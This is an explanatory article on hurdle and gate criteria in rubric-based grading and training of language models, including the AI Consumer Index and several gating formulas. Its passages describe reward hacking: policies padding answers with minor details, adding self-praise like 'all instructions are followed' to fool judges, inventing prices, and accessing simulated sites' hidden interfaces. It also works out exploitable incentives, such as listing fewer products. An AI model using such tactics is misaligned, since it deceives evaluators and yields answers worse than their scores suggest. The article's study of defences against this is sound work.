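# Hurdle criteria in rubric-based grading: pass-or-fail gates and reward hacking

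## What is a hurdle criterion, and what problem does it address?

Rubric-based grading scores open-ended answers, such as medical advice or a travel plan, against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Developers of large language models use rubrics to compare models and, increasingly since 2025, to train them. A hurdle criterion is one that an answer must meet before anything else in it earns points. Suppose a user asks for a flight that lands in Lisbon before noon, and the model recommends one that lands at 3 p.m. Under an ordinary rubric, the answer can still earn points for stating the fare and the baggage allowance. If "recommends a flight that lands before noon" is a hurdle, the answer scores zero.

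A gate is a pass-or-fail check that sets the whole score to zero if the answer fails it, and a hurdle is a gate that requires something to be present. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a benchmark of everyday consumer tasks, has hurdles that "gatekeep further rewards". Exams and hiring have long used the same device. For example, a candidate may have to pass every exam paper, or hold a licence before an employer reads the rest of the application. Researchers have studied such pass rules in human testing.

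Designers add hurdles to stop models from earning points without doing the task. The effect is easy to see in a single answer, but much less obvious when a model trains against the score for hundreds of steps and can adapt to what it rewards.

### From criteria to a score

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace rubrics to educational measurement. That field distinguishes analytic rubrics, which judge each criterion separately, from holistic rubrics, which combine all the criteria into a single judgment. Rubrics for language models are mostly analytic, though some designs give the grader the whole list of criteria and ask for one overall score.

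Developers use rubrics to train models on tasks that a program can't check, such as giving a worried parent good advice. Training has worked very well where a program can check the result, as it can with a sum or a piece of code that has tests. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes the obvious substitute for such checks, asking a second language model for a rating, and lists its biases. Such raters tend to favour long answers and answers they wrote themselves, for example. A rubric replaces the broad question "how good is this?" with narrow yes-or-no questions. The language model that answers them is called the judge, though a person can do the same job.

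Each criterion *j* carries a weight *w<sub>j</sub>* that expresses its importance. The judge returns a verdict *c<sub>j</sub>*, equal to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The usual score is the normalised weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With positive weights the result lies between 0 and 1, whatever the length of the rubric, which makes scores comparable across prompts.

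*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the standard example. The team collected about 20,000 medical prompts and roughly as many scientific ones. For each prompt, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria under four labels. Essential criteria (weight 1.0) cover critical facts and safety checks, important ones (0.7) cover key reasoning, optional ones (0.3) cover style and extra depth, and pitfalls (0.9) cover common mistakes. The team set these weights by hand for the weighted sum. They phrased the pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake.

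The formula has hardly changed since. *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) uses it as the training reward, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a weighted sum as the most common choice in rubric-based training.

### The same score as result and as reward

In a benchmark, evaluators give several models the same tasks, average each model's scores and publish the results as a ranking. HealthBench, the benchmark on which Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical models, consists of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics.

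In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. The model being trained is called the policy, and each answer it produces during training is a rollout. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to *DeepSeekMath*, compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts for the same prompt. In the version described in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes rollouts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per prompt and trained for 300 steps.

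A rubric score can become a training reward without being changed. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for rubric evaluation, uses the judge's normalised score as the reward on 402 prompts from a set that tests instruction following. The policy's mean score in training rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined.

Grading errors matter more after the switch to training, however. Yu and colleagues point out that a badly applied rubric only adds noise when the set of answers is fixed, whereas in training any systematic error becomes an incentive. The policy produces more answers like the ones that scored well, including those that scored well for a bad reason.

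### What a missed essential criterion costs

In the instructions for their science rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues define an essential criterion as one whose "omission invalidates the response". The medical instructions are just as strict. The weighted sum doesn't reflect this, because an answer that omits an essential point loses only that criterion's share of the total weight.

One of their published examples describes a patient with severe metabolic acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The usual formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but a rapid full correction is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria (apply the formula, recommend the 150), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that total 5.3. An answer that does everything except state the recommended dose scores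 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81, even though the question asked for the dose. The result is similar with the average mix of criteria in the medical dataset, where missing one essential criterion leaves a score of about 0.82.

Scoring of this kind is compensatory, meaning that points on some criteria make up for failure on others. Yu and colleagues gate their essential criteria because a plain weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory".

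Compensation can also cause the wrong answer to rank first. In the Lisbon flight example, suppose arrival before noon is an essential criterion with weight 3, and seven minor criteria have weight 1 each: the fare, the airline, the duration, the number of stops, the baggage allowance, the departure terminal and a booking link. An answer that recommends the afternoon flight and supplies all seven details scores 7, while one that recommends a morning flight and gives only the fare and the airline scores 5.

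| Answer | Essential criterion (3) | Minor criteria (7 × 1) | Weighted sum | With a hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon flight, every detail | missed | 7 met | 0.7 | 0 |
| Morning flight, two details | met | 2 met | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hurdle column multiplies the weighted sum by 1 if the answer meets the essential criterion and by 0 if it does not. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, uses the same kind of multiplier for its mandatory requirements. If these two answers were the only rollouts in a GRPO group, training on the weighted sum would make the afternoon flight more likely, while training on the gated score would make it less likely.

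A heavier weight on the essential criterion partly solves the same problem. If that criterion has weight *w*, the afternoon answer scores 7/(*w* + 7). The weight has to exceed 7 before every answer with a suitable flight outranks every answer without one, and at a weight of 8 the afternoon answer still scores 0.47. Lowering that score to 0.1 takes a weight of 63, at which point the minor criteria have little effect because all the answers with a suitable flight score between 0.9 and 1. A hurdle at the original weight of 3 gives the afternoon answer a zero and keeps the range for answers with a suitable flight at 0.3 to 1.

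Another option is to drop the minor criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found that a policy trained on essential criteria alone scored 34.9% on a held-out part of HealthBench, against 37.2% for one trained on full rubrics. The gap is small, and HealthBench may favour breadth because it also uses detailed rubrics. Still, the result gives some reason to keep the minor criteria and make them conditional.

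Aich and colleagues measure how little a serious omission can lower the score in rubrics written by people. Their measure, "failure score retention", is the share of the score that an answer keeps when it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. Where a rubric has several core criteria, they use the one whose failure lowers the score least. The flight rubric, with its single core criterion, has a retention of 0.7. Across 60 rubrics by human experts, covering professional tasks and command-line work, the mean was 0.95. This is a worst case by construction, and "core" rests on the votes of five expert personas simulated by a language model, so a panel that called criteria core too readily would push the figure up. It is harder to justify that in 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the heavier criteria tended to be the ones the panel thought less essential.

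*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a more direct test. The experimenters edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them under the weighted sum. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase moved it. Naming a concrete item, such as a test or drug, without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, so an answer that made both changes could score well above the original.

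### Reward hacking

A policy that learns to do this is reward hacking, meaning it raises the measured score without providing the quality the score is meant to represent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward, which training optimises, with the true reward, which people care about. The pair is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

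In one version of their cleaning robot example, the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the robot earns 1 for each room. It therefore earns more by cleaning the attic and the bedroom than by cleaning only the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the kitchen. The fare, the terminal and the other flight details in the Lisbon rubric are like the attic and the bedroom, because together they can earn more points than something that matters more.

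Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is constant. A gated score is also a proxy, so a hurdle can block one way of hacking a rubric but cannot make the rubric unhackable.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of trouble. In verifier failure, the judge credits criteria that stronger judges reject. In rubric-design limitations, even strong judges who follow the rubric prefer answers that judges without a rubric rate as worse. *Rubric Dropout* uses "reward hacking" more narrowly, for a policy that learns to cater to the preferences of its training judge.

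In the Lisbon example, every verdict on both answers is correct, but adding them up ranks the answers in the wrong order. A hurdle fixes that problem but doesn't improve the verdicts. Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble in practice comes from the addition. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it mainly to what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the way scores are combined does its own damage, even when the wording of the criteria stays fixed.

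### Something required, something forbidden

A veto criterion is a gate that sets the score to zero when the judge finds something forbidden, such as a known trick. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) writes vetoes during training. At each step, the judge compares the highest-scoring rollout for a prompt with a reference answer from a stronger model. If the judge concludes that the rollout gamed a criterion, it either rewrites that criterion or adds a new one, labeled "Resist", that prohibits the trick. From then on, any answer to that prompt that breaks a Resist criterion scores zero.

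*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a milder hurdle for image generators. When a check detects a known exploit, the trainer cancels any positive reward for matching people's preferences but leaves negative rewards unchanged. The model gets no bonus for avoiding the exploit, because that would be another reward it could game.

Hurdles and Resist-style vetoes both multiply the score by one or zero, but a veto catches only tricks that a person or model has already noticed and described. An empty answer passes every veto because it breaks no prohibition, though it fails any sensible hurdle. The designer of a hurdle does not need a list of tricks, but must say in advance what a successful answer contains, in words that a judge can apply.

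That takes one line for the Lisbon flight, but medical advice is harder. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reproduces an answer from a policy trained on a weighted sum. The answer doesn't tell the user to call 911 until after 2,165 characters, yet it would pass a hurdle that requires only that instruction.

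## How does the AI Consumer Index use hurdles?

Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to write tests and training data for AI developers, published the AI Consumer Index in December 2025. The 47 experts who wrote it for the company had to specify in advance what a successful answer contains, for requests as ordinary as choosing a wedding present or fixing a light that won't turn on. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* has the clearest published use of the word "hurdle" in rubric grading. It explains why the benchmark uses hurdles, gives the order of the grading steps, and includes a complete rubric with its hurdle marked.

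### The tasks and their hurdles

The benchmark has 80 public tasks and 400 hidden ones, 100 each in shopping, food, gaming and DIY. A typical task combines a request with a persona, a short description of the user. An expert in the field then writes the rubric. Stylists and personal shoppers write the rubrics for shopping, chefs and nutritionists for food, and tradespeople for DIY. The criteria have no weights. The expert also decides whether each criterion is a hurdle and whether it needs a grounding check, which tests a claim in the answer against the web pages the model relied on.

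| Domain (hidden tasks) | Criteria per task | Hurdles per task | Criteria with a grounding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIY | 10.71 | 1.01 | none |
| Food | 7.65 | 1.67 | none |
| Gaming | 5.41 | 1.35 | 42% |
| Shopping | 5.21 | 1.25 | 74% |
| All | 7.25 | 1.32 | 29% |

Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2025), writes in the announcement *Introducing the AI Consumer Index* that every rubric has at least one hurdle. Some have two, according to the paper. If none has more than two, about a third of all tasks and two-thirds of the food tasks have a second hurdle.

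The AI Consumer Index uses hurdles that "capture the core goal of the prompt". In shopping, the answer must recommend the product the user asked for, and in DIY, it must solve the problem. The paper uses hurdles because some criteria are so broad that an irrelevant answer can meet them, such as one that returns "*any* item under \$50". If the user wanted headphones, a \$30 toaster would still earn the point for price.

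One of the public gaming tasks, in the version that the Hugging Face user Bertievidgen uploaded, has a point that is even easier to earn. The task asks for two more games by the director of a linked game, and an ordinary criterion in its rubric reads "Does not introduce 'Resident Evil'". An unrelated response, such as a recipe, would meet that criterion, so the rubric needs a hurdle to stop it from scoring.

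With so few hurdles per task, experts had to leave out requirements that others might consider essential. DIY rubrics are the longest but almost always have a single hurdle. That hurdle requires a solution, so a safety warning is presumably an ordinary criterion. An answer that explains a dangerous repair without a warning would then lose about a tenth of the available points. The ten models that Mercor tested passed the safety-warning criteria only 31% to 58% of the time.

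### The order of grading

One judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades every answer, starting with the hurdles. The paper doesn't separately discuss tasks with two hurdles, but presumably an answer has to pass both before its other criteria count.

In DIY and food, an answer that passes then earns one point for each criterion it meets. In gaming and shopping, the judge first looks only at the text of the answer. If a criterion asks for a price below \$100, for example, an answer that doesn't state one gets 0 for that criterion. An answer that does state one earns 1 if the criterion needs no grounding check. If the criterion does need a check, the judge compares the claim with the model's web sources, and the answer earns 1 if they support the claim and loses 1 if they don't.

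The final score divides the total by the number of criteria, *n*. Writing *g<sub>j</sub>* for the result on criterion *j*, which can be 1, 0 or −1:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j & \text{if the answer passes its hurdles} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Scores in gaming and shopping can therefore fall below zero, in theory as far as −100%. The scoring is meant to reward a model for meeting criteria, penalize it for making things up, and give it zero if it returns nothing or misses the user's main goal.

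The grounding check has several steps, and each can go wrong. Software collects the links in the answer and in the search record supplied by the model's provider. A language model extracts the main claims and picks out the relevant links, and scrapers fetch the pages, including transcripts of YouTube videos. The paper mentions "a small number of errors", which it attributes to the variety of websites. It gives no error rate, though an error here can change the score more than an ordinary grading mistake. If the scraper can't read a page that states the correct price, the criterion can go from 1 to −1, a loss of two points.

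The penalty also affects whether a model should include a claim it is unsure of. If the sources support a share *p* of a model's claims, each checked claim adds 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is negative when *p* is below one half. GPT 5.1 passed 70.8% of its grounding checks, so it gained an average of about 0.42 points per checked claim. Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.0%, so it lost an average of 0.24 points per checked claim and would have scored higher by leaving out any checked detail that the hurdle didn't require.

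Mercor's prompts encourage models to make many claims. Experts first wrote very simple prompts, and models often left out links and prices that the experts expected. To make the grading fair, Mercor added a sentence to most prompts outside DIY. In shopping, Mercor uses this sentence to ask the model to say whether each product meets each requirement and to include links and prices. Most of the resulting shopping claims go through a grounding check.

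### A worked example: two laptops under \$800

The paper prints the full rubric for public task 676. In the task, a school concierge in Halifax, Canada, wants to buy a laptop as a wedding present for his younger brother, who will pay half. He asks for two models with at least 512 GB of storage that can run the strategy game *Total War: WARHAMMER 2* "without any lag", and the budget is \$800 after tax.

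The hurdle in this nine-criterion rubric is "Recommends laptops that cost CAD \$800 or less." The other criteria require two laptops, a purchase link for each, a graphics card and a processor above set benchmark scores, enough memory and storage, and suitable versions of Windows and DirectX, the graphics software the game uses. Every criterion except the number of laptops needs a grounding check.

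A price limit is a surprising choice of hurdle, because an irrelevant item under \$50 can satisfy that kind of criterion. The word "laptops" in the criterion rules out a toaster, but not a cheap laptop that can't run the game.

The answers in the table below are invented. The hurdle counts as one of the nine criteria, and every detail is correct and has a source unless otherwise noted. The last column gives the scores under the same rubric without the hurdle.

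| Invented answer | Hurdle | ACE score | Without the hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cheap laptops, too weak for the game | passed | 7/9 = 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Two suitable laptops, slightly over budget | failed | 0 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Two laptops with sourced prices and no other details | passed | 2/9 = 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Two laptops with sourced prices and seven invented details | passed | −5/9 = −0.56 | −0.56 |
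| Two laptops over budget, with seven invented details | failed | 0 | −6/9 = −0.67 |

The weak laptops miss the graphics and processor criteria but score 0.78. If they missed only the graphics criterion, they would score 0.89, and the game would still lag. The suitable pair scores 0. A buyer who can't spend more than \$800 has no use for either pair. A buyer who could find another \$15 would want the suitable laptops, and it's hard to think of a buyer who would want the weak ones. For the buyer with the extra \$15, a plain sum would rank the two answers correctly, but the hurdle reverses them.

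The user wants a laptop that is both cheap enough and fast enough, but the rubric makes only the price a hurdle. ACE allows a second hurdle, and adding one for the graphics card would also give a zero to answers that recommend weak laptops. However, it would give the judge another chance to zero a good answer by mistake.

In the last two rows, both answers invent seven details, and one is also over budget. The over-budget answer scores higher because failing the hurdle cancels its penalties along with its points. A model that can't support its claims therefore scores higher by failing the hurdle than by passing it. It is safer to give two sourced prices and stop, as in the third row. At Gemini 3 Pro's average grounding rate, adding the seven details would lower the expected score from 0.22 to 0.04, while at GPT 5.1's rate it would raise the score to 0.55.

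The wording of the hurdle causes a smaller problem. The user's limit is \$800 after tax, but the criterion doesn't mention tax. A laptop listed at \$790 goes over the budget once tax is added, so the judge has to decide whether "cost" means the listed price. That decision would be worth a ninth of the score on an ordinary criterion, but on a hurdle it can decide whether an otherwise perfect answer scores 1 or 0.

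### If the model invents the price

In task 676, the price criterion is a hurdle that also needs a grounding check. Suppose the suitable laptops cost \$815 each and the model states \$795. The text of the answer meets the criterion, but the source contradicts the stated price. The paper describes the grounding check as happening "once the hurdle is passed", but it doesn't explain what happens when the hurdle itself fails that check.

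If an unsupported price counts as a failed hurdle, the answer scores 0, the same as an answer that states the true price. If the judge applies the hurdle to the text alone, the answer passes, loses a point for the price and earns the other eight. That makes 7/9, so the model would raise its score from 0 to 0.78 by taking \$20 off the price. The penalty might also stand while the rest of the score disappears, which would give −1/9. The paper leaves unclear which outcome applies, though the evaluation code Mercor published with the benchmark must settle it.

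The gap affects real results, because models often gave prices that their sources didn't support. On the shopping criteria about price, average scores ranged from −28% for Gemini 3 Pro to 23% for GPT 5.1, and four of the ten models averaged below zero. A negative average means unsupported prices outnumbered supported ones. Averages for purchase links were lower, from −54% to 15%.

### Every product has to qualify

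A model might also try to pass a hurdle by listing many products. If each laptop has a one in ten chance of meeting the requirement, a list of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one that does. ACE blocks this by requiring every recommended product to meet the criterion and, where there is a grounding check, to have support in the sources. If a model gives prices for three products and invents one of them, it scores −1 on that criterion. The ACE paper says the rule is meant to prevent models from "spamming recommendations". *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related rule against listing alternative answers in a later Mercor benchmark.

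Under this rule, an answer scores zero if any product it recommends fails a hurdle. A perfect laptop at \$780 earns nothing if the second recommendation is over the price limit at \$810. If each product independently has a 90% chance of meeting the hurdle, an answer with two products passes 81% of the time and an answer with three passes 73% of the time.

A public gaming task shows the effect with three products. A language learner will stay with a Mexican couple and their three children, and asks for three games that take less than an hour and have a single rule book in English and Spanish. The bilingual rule book is the hurdle. The four ordinary criteria require three games, at least six players, a minimum age of six or younger, and a playing time of up to 60 minutes. If two games meet every criterion but the third has its Spanish rules in a separate booklet, the answer scores 0. An answer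 whose three games all have bilingual rule books but seat only four players scores 0.8, even though the learner and the family couldn't all play together.

The upload by Bertievidgen also changed "games" to "board games" in this prompt. Rule books come mainly with board games, so a model that took the original "games" to include video games could have lost every point.

The rule can also reward models for recommending fewer products than the user wanted. In task 676, the number of laptops is an ordinary criterion, so a model that recommends only one loses just one of nine points. Let *p* be the chance that a laptop meets the price hurdle. If everything else is right, two laptops score *p*² on average. One laptop scores 8*p*/9, if the judge accepts it under criteria written in the plural. Recommending one laptop therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is below 8/9, or about 89%. Making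 the number of laptops a hurdle too would remove this incentive, but a model that could find only one good laptop would get no credit.

### The 2025 scores

Mercor tested ten models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the end of November 2025. All could search the web, and each answered every task eight times, for a total of 32,000 answers. GPT 5 came first with 56.1%, followed by o3 Pro with 55.2% and GPT 5.1 with 55.1%. Foody instead names GPT 5.1 as the top model, with 56.1%. The discrepancy matters little, because the 95% confidence interval for GPT 5 is 52.8% to 59.4% and the intervals for the other two are nearly the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the judge, came last with 31.9%, so any preference for its own answers can't have helped it much.

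These results are now mainly of historical interest. In January 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026) still listed ACE as Mercor's benchmark for consumer applications, and Mercor updated the public tasks in April. But by November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page, which lists results for much newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 family, had no ACE scores. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, which describes the tests the company runs, also left out ACE.

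When a model answered the same task eight times, the standard deviation of its scores averaged 16.4 percentage points, ranging from 14.7 for Opus 4.1 to 19.3 for o3. The paper attributes this variation partly to randomness in the models' answers and partly to hurdles and grounding checks. Hurdles would certainly add variation, because in a rubric of average length, missing one ordinary criterion lowers the score by about 14 points, while missing the hurdle lowers an answer that would otherwise score 80% to zero. The variation hardly affects the ranking, since over 3,200 answers per model it adds only about 0.3 points to the standard error of the overall score. For a single task, the average of eight runs still has a standard error of about 6 points.

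The paper doesn't show how much of this variation comes from hurdles, because it doesn't rescore the answers without them or report how many zeros they caused. For DIY and food, counting the zeros would give the number of failed hurdles, since any answer that passes its hurdle earns at least one point. In gaming and shopping, a zero can also result from gains and penalties that cancel out.

The published averages limit how many answers could have failed a hurdle. No answer can score above 100%, so GPT 5's average of 70.1% in food means that at most 30% of its food answers failed one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 42.9%, the maximum is 57%. The true figures could be far lower, since answers that pass the hurdles also lose points on ordinary criteria.

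The number of grounding checks gives another rough limit. Over eight runs, the gaming and shopping tasks allow about 4,900 checks per model. The judge made 4,209 for o3 Pro and only 2,517 for Opus 4.1. In the remaining cases, either the answer failed a hurdle or its text didn't meet the criterion, and the paper doesn't report the two separately.

The paper also doesn't report training any model against an ACE rubric. It presents the grading method as a way to "minimize reward hacking", and Foody says the same of the hurdles in particular, but the ten models tested were finished products answering a fixed set of tasks. Their answers can't show whether a model rewarded with these scores would learn to recommend a single laptop, or to take \$20 off the price.

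## What forms do gates take, and how is the score computed?

The AI Consumer Index scores an answer as a sum if it passes the hurdles and as zero if it doesn't. Other designs allow a partial miss, check for tricks instead of the user's goal, or lower the score without reducing it to zero. Scoring the same answers under each design shows how much these choices matter.

Suppose the Lisbon flight example now has five criteria of equal weight. The two essential ones are that every recommended flight lands before noon and that it leaves on the user's date. Two more require the answer to state the fare and the baggage allowance. The fifth forbids the answer from praising itself to impress the judge.

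Four invented answers each miss one criterion. The "no baggage" answer leaves out the baggage allowance, the "afternoon" answer recommends a flight that lands at 3 p.m., the "mixed" answer offers one morning flight and one afternoon flight, and the "boastful" answer calls itself perfect. With a yes-or-no judge, a plain weighted sum gives all four 0.8. An empty answer gets 0.2 because it contains no boasting. A "hacked" answer meets all five criteria and scores 1, but the model got its data from a simulated airline site through an internal interface that a real site wouldn't leave open.

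### The product rule

The simplest design multiplies a base score *S* by the verdicts of the gates:

$$\text{score} = S \times \prod_{k \in G} g_k$$

*G* is the set of gates, and each *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the answer passes that gate and 0 if it fails.

Li and colleagues write new prohibitions during training and gate on them, aiming to make gaming "categorically unprofitable". They use the share of criteria met as *S*. But the prohibitions also count towards *S*, so an empty answer to the flight request still scores 0.2. If training added four more prohibitions and nothing else, the empty answer would meet five of nine criteria and score 0.56.

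A gate can also sit outside the sum. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, test whether agents, which are models that work through a task with tools, can use "skills", documents that set out a procedure. The agent sees only a skill's name and a short description until it opens the file. Its score is

$$\text{SU} = g \times (0.7\,C + 0.3\,B)$$

where *g* is 1 if the agent opens the right file, *C* is the weighted share of prescribed steps it follows, and *B* is the weighted share of prohibitions it respects. Opening the file earns nothing by itself. The gate is there because an agent can easily respect prohibitions it has never read: in one setup, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the right skill in 32% of runs but averaged 0.66 on *B* across all of them.

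*KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge work, does pay for passing. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion gets 0, and any other answer gets

$$0.40 + 0.35\,\bar{g} + 0.25\,\bar{i}$$

where the two averages are the shares of "good-to-have" and "ideal" criteria it meets. The lowest passing score is therefore 0.40, well clear of a failure. The benchmark's designers argue that expertise is "conjunctive": a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it reads.

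*Bank-World* reaches the same zero by subtraction. In its single-turn tasks, the code subtracts 1 from the score for each failed mandatory criterion and raises any negative result to zero. The two methods give the same result because the base score is always between 0 and 1. They would give different results in the AI Consumer Index, where penalties can push an answer's score below zero even if it passed its hurdles. The subtraction method would raise that score to zero.

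The base score can also come from a measurement instead of a list of verdicts. In one task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent writes instructions for a milling machine, and the score measures how closely the simulated part matches a reference shape, with 70% of the weight on the share of the surface within 0.3 mm and 30% on the share within 2 mm. The score counts only if machining software first confirms that the tool doesn't collide with anything or gouge the part. *Agents' Last Exam* calls this pattern "gate-and-score" and uses it to guard against work that only looks close to correct.

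### When an essential criterion is only partly met

Some judges can give half marks, and a gate then needs a rule for them. Yu and colleagues, who train models to answer questions about images, treat a score below 0.5 as a failure and a score from 0.5 up to 1 as partial success. Their reward is

$$\tilde r = m_{\text{content}} \times m_{\text{format}} \times \sum_k w_k\,\tilde s_k$$

The content mask *m*<sub>content</sub> is 0 if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and 1 otherwise. The format mask is 0 if the answer falls into a repetition loop, mixes languages or breaks a similar rule. A separate rule gives 0 to any answer over the length limit.

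A judge of this kind would give the mixed flight answer half a mark for arrival time. The mask allows one half mark on an essential criterion, so the answer scores 0.9, more than the complete morning answer that omitted the baggage allowance. If the mixed answer also offered flights on two different dates and got half a mark for date, its weighted sum would be 0.8, but the mask would reduce it to zero.

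The marks in this formula are not the raw ones. On many of the criteria that code checks, scores bunch together in a narrow range. If the code compares text by edit distance, for example, which counts the changes needed to turn one string into another, answers with one mistake and ten mistakes can both score above 0.9. To spread such scores out, the trainer rescales each criterion within the group of rollouts for the same prompt:

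$$\tilde s = \ell + \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}\,(u - \ell)$$

Here *ℓ* is 0 if the group's lowest score is below a threshold *τ* and 0.5 otherwise, while *u* is 1 if the highest score is above *τ* and 0.5 otherwise. These limits prevent a group of answers that are all bad from reaching full marks through rescaling alone. A separate rule handles groups in which every rollout has the same score.

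With *τ* at 0.5, rescaling leaves marks of 0, ½ and 1 unchanged but can alter finer scores. Because the mask uses the rescaled marks, whether an answer passes can depend on the other answers in its group. Suppose a task has two essential criteria, and the rollouts score between 0.91 and 0.98 on each. A rollout with 0.97 on both is rescaled to about 0.93 on both. Under the formula as written, both criteria then count as only partly met, so the reward is zero. GRPO only compares rollouts within a group, so a standard that varies between groups is usable in training, but a benchmark couldn't use it to compare models.

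### A named error that cancels a correct answer

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, also train on questions about images, but they gate on errors. Their reward combines the final answer with the rubric:

$$R = v\left[\alpha R_{\text{ans}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \rho_j s_j\right]$$

*R*<sub>ans</sub> is 1 if the final answer matches the reference, each *ρ<sub>j</sub>* is a criterion's share of the total positive weight, and the training run sets *α* to 0.5. The factor *v*, which the paper describes in words but leaves out of its equation, is 0 when the judge confirms a "pitfall", a mistake or hallucination that the rubric names in advance. A model that reads a chart correctly but also states a forbidden value therefore scores zero on both terms. The veto is this severe because one unsupported object or chart value can undermine an otherwise plausible response. It does not apply to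 the separate format reward.

Essential criteria don't act as gates in this way. The instructions for writing the rubrics call them the "validity floor" of a response, yet a response that misses one loses only that criterion's weight. If the recommended flight counts as the final answer, the afternoon answer loses the answer term and one of four positive criteria but still scores 0.38. The boastful answer scores zero. The instructions give pitfalls a weight of only −1 or −2, compared with up to 5 for an essential criterion, but the weight makes no difference when a single pitfall can reduce the whole score to zero.

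The judge sees the response and the criterion but not the image, so it can't notice a false claim that the rubric doesn't describe.

### Every criterion as a gate

An all-or-nothing reward is the product rule without a base score. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) writes it as

$$\text{score} = \prod_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

so the answer scores 1 if it meets all *n* criteria and 0 if it misses any.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) use this all-or-nothing reward to train a model to follow complicated instructions. They choose it because it is simple and effective. One of their examples asks for a list of hikes in the Ozarks and has seven criteria. The response meets six, but its headings are only bold when they should be bold, italic and underlined. It would score 6/7, or 0.86, under a plain average, but 0 under the all-or-nothing rule.

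The rule also turns any criterion added later into a gate. In their first experiments, He and colleagues found the policy adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. They then added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against answers that break off before the end. Under the rule, an answer that violates either criterion fails outright, whereas an average over nine criteria would deduct only a ninth of the maximum score.

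They also define a hybrid score, which is half the all-or-nothing score and half the plain average. The hikes answer would get 0.43, and any answer that missed a criterion would score below 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a less strict version that groups the criteria, and an answer must meet every criterion in a group to earn that group's points.

### Gates in a fixed order

OpenEnv is a software library for building the environments in which agents train. Its documentation, OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, describes a `Gate` that wraps any scoring function and a `Sequential` container that runs several in order. For a child score *s* and a threshold *t*, the gate returns

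$$\text{Gate}(s, t) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s \ge t \\ 0 & \text{if } s < t \end{cases}$$

`Sequential` stops and returns 0 as soon as one step returns exactly 0. Later steps never run, so a program that doesn't compile triggers no test runs or calls to a judge. The documentation gives avoiding this unnecessary work as one reason for the design.

In its main example, code must compile and then pass at least half the tests to receive a weighted sum of its test score (0.7) and style score (0.3). A program with full marks for style gets 0.65 if it passes 50% of the tests and zero if it passes 49%.

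In OpenEnv's source code, `Sequential` returns only the last step's score if every step passes. In the flight example, suppose the designer gates on arrival time and date, then averages the other three criteria. The default threshold is 1, so the mixed answer fails because of its half mark. If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.5, the mixed answer passes and scores 1, because the half mark is discarded.

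A gate's effect also depends on where it sits in the formula. One example in the documentation puts the compile gate inside a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.2. Failing it zeroes only that share, so code that doesn't compile can still score up to 0.3 for style.

### A second grader for cheating

Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026), in *LifeVal*, OpenAI's benchmark of personal tasks such as managing money or moving apartments, use one grader for the rubric and another for cheating. Both are GPT-5.6. If *r* is the rubric score and *h* is 1 when the second grader finds that the model hacked its environment, the final score is

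$$\text{score} = (1 - h) \times r$$

The agents work on simulated websites, and any access to a simulation's internal interfaces counts as hacking, whether or not the access helped the agent. The stated reason is that real sites are unlikely to leave such interfaces open, so an agent that uses one hasn't shown that it can do the task.

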